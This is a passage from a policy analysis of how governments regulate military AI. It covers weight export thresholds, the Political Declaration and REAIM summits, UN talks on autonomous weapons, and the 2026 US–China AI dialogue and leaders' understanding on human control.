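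Supporters can reply that frontier models matter for other military work, such as planning, intelligence analysis and hacking, and that munitions lists can cover software built for a listed weapon. These are fair arguments for the control as a security measure, but they don't help much with norms, because the military use that worries most governments is choosing whom to attack. A threshold low enough to cover the model that processes a drone's camera images would also cover thousands of harmless civilian models.

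### Agreements about how armies use AI

Some governments have tried to agree directly on how militaries should use AI. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will review AI weapons for legality, test them for defined uses, train the people who operate them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, applies to the endorsing state's own forces, and covers image recognition in a drone as well as frontier models. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage in the revised text of November 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

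The declaration came out at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more specific "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's final declaration, and the United States and China declined. The next summit is in Nairobi in April 2027.

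Support has therefore shrunk as the texts have become more detailed, and the two countries with the strongest models have both reduced their support. The summits still give defence officials from dozens of smaller states a common vocabulary, which they will need when they buy these systems.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN discussions that followed as a new forum for international norms. In October 2026 the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control over weapons. The United States replied that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence".

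The UN has a separate and older process on autonomous weapons, under the convention that includes the protocol on incendiary weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. A week-long conference ended on 21 November with a promise of more talks within two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). About 100 countries supported regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 163 states behind a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, so the obstacle is a small number of states that make them.

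The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has tried a less formal approach. In October it launched a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). It is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies and studying how armed groups misuse AI. All five major nuclear powers have helped to fund the institute's new centre on AI, whereas none of the declarations has won support from all five. But funding research commits them to much less than accepting limits would, and the institute's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

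All these agreements address military use but lack inspectors and penalties, while a weights licence has legal penalties but regulates only access to the weights. Governments could make weights easier to obtain for states that accept rules on military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose its 18 favoured destinations mainly because they prevented diversion. It could have added a condition on military conduct, such as endorsing the Political Declaration and publishing a policy on human control. Governments that wanted the best models would then have had a reason to accept the rules. The offer would be more persuasive if the United States were still signing such declarations itself.

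### Do the matching thresholds mean agreement?

The US rule of January 2025 and China's draft of October 2026 both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations and share some exemptions. In the missile regime, a shared definition came first and other habits followed, so this match might look like the start of something similar.

The purposes of the two controls make this unlikely. The US rule was meant mainly to keep American weights away from China, and China's draft mainly protects Chinese know-how from foreign competitors. Each government would treat the other's companies as the buyers to worry about most. Members of the missile regime agreed on which transfers they all wanted to prevent, and they told each other which exports they had refused so that no member would undercut another. Washington and Beijing have no such arrangement for weights. The US has had no threshold since 19 November,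 and the Chinese ministries probably chose the same number it had used because that number was already well known. If the two governments ever wanted to talk about limits, the shared number would leave them one less thing to settle.

Both sides share an interest, since their officials worry about what terrorists and criminals could do with strong models. Rivals have agreed on that basis before, as when Wassenaar members, including Russia, adopted criteria for exporting shoulder-fired missiles. But neither control would stop developers from publishing weights, which armed groups could then download.

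### The US–China dialogue

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in the dialogue's name, which the White House gives as "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing as "AI Dialogue". Both say it will cover risks and benefits. According to China's commerce ministry, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of the trade talks, so economic officials are running a discussion with military implications.

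Neither statement mentions weights or export controls. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely subjects for the next round: how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said technical talks had taken place but there was nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

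The leaders then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the bureau removed its weights entry. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to keep its lead.

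This is the closest the two countries have come to a conduct norm for military AI, but the norm is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account did not mention limits on military systems, and raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

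Bessent's own words leave a similar gap. "Any military decisions" would include a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile, which has to fire within seconds, but "major military actions" probably would not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi set a clearer precedent by agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one identifiable decision that both governments already take at the highest level.

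Weight controls played no visible part in either understanding. In 2024 neither country controlled frontier weights, and in 2026 the American control was disappearing and the Chinese one was a draft. Both governments were restricting each other's access to technology at the time, but their leaders still agreed on a principle about human control. There is no sign that the restrictions helped, unless Bessent is right that an American lead makes talks easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the US lead gives him more room to approve them. Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

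Weights could most easily enter the talks through the incident channel. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in the same article, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model. If it did, Washington might have to tell Beijing about the theft of an American developer's weights when Chinese intelligence would be one of the first suspects. Both governments would find that conversation difficult. A theft by a criminal group is a more promising case, because both countries would be exposed to whoever bought the weights, and each would want to know quickly which model had been stolen and what it could do.

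The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
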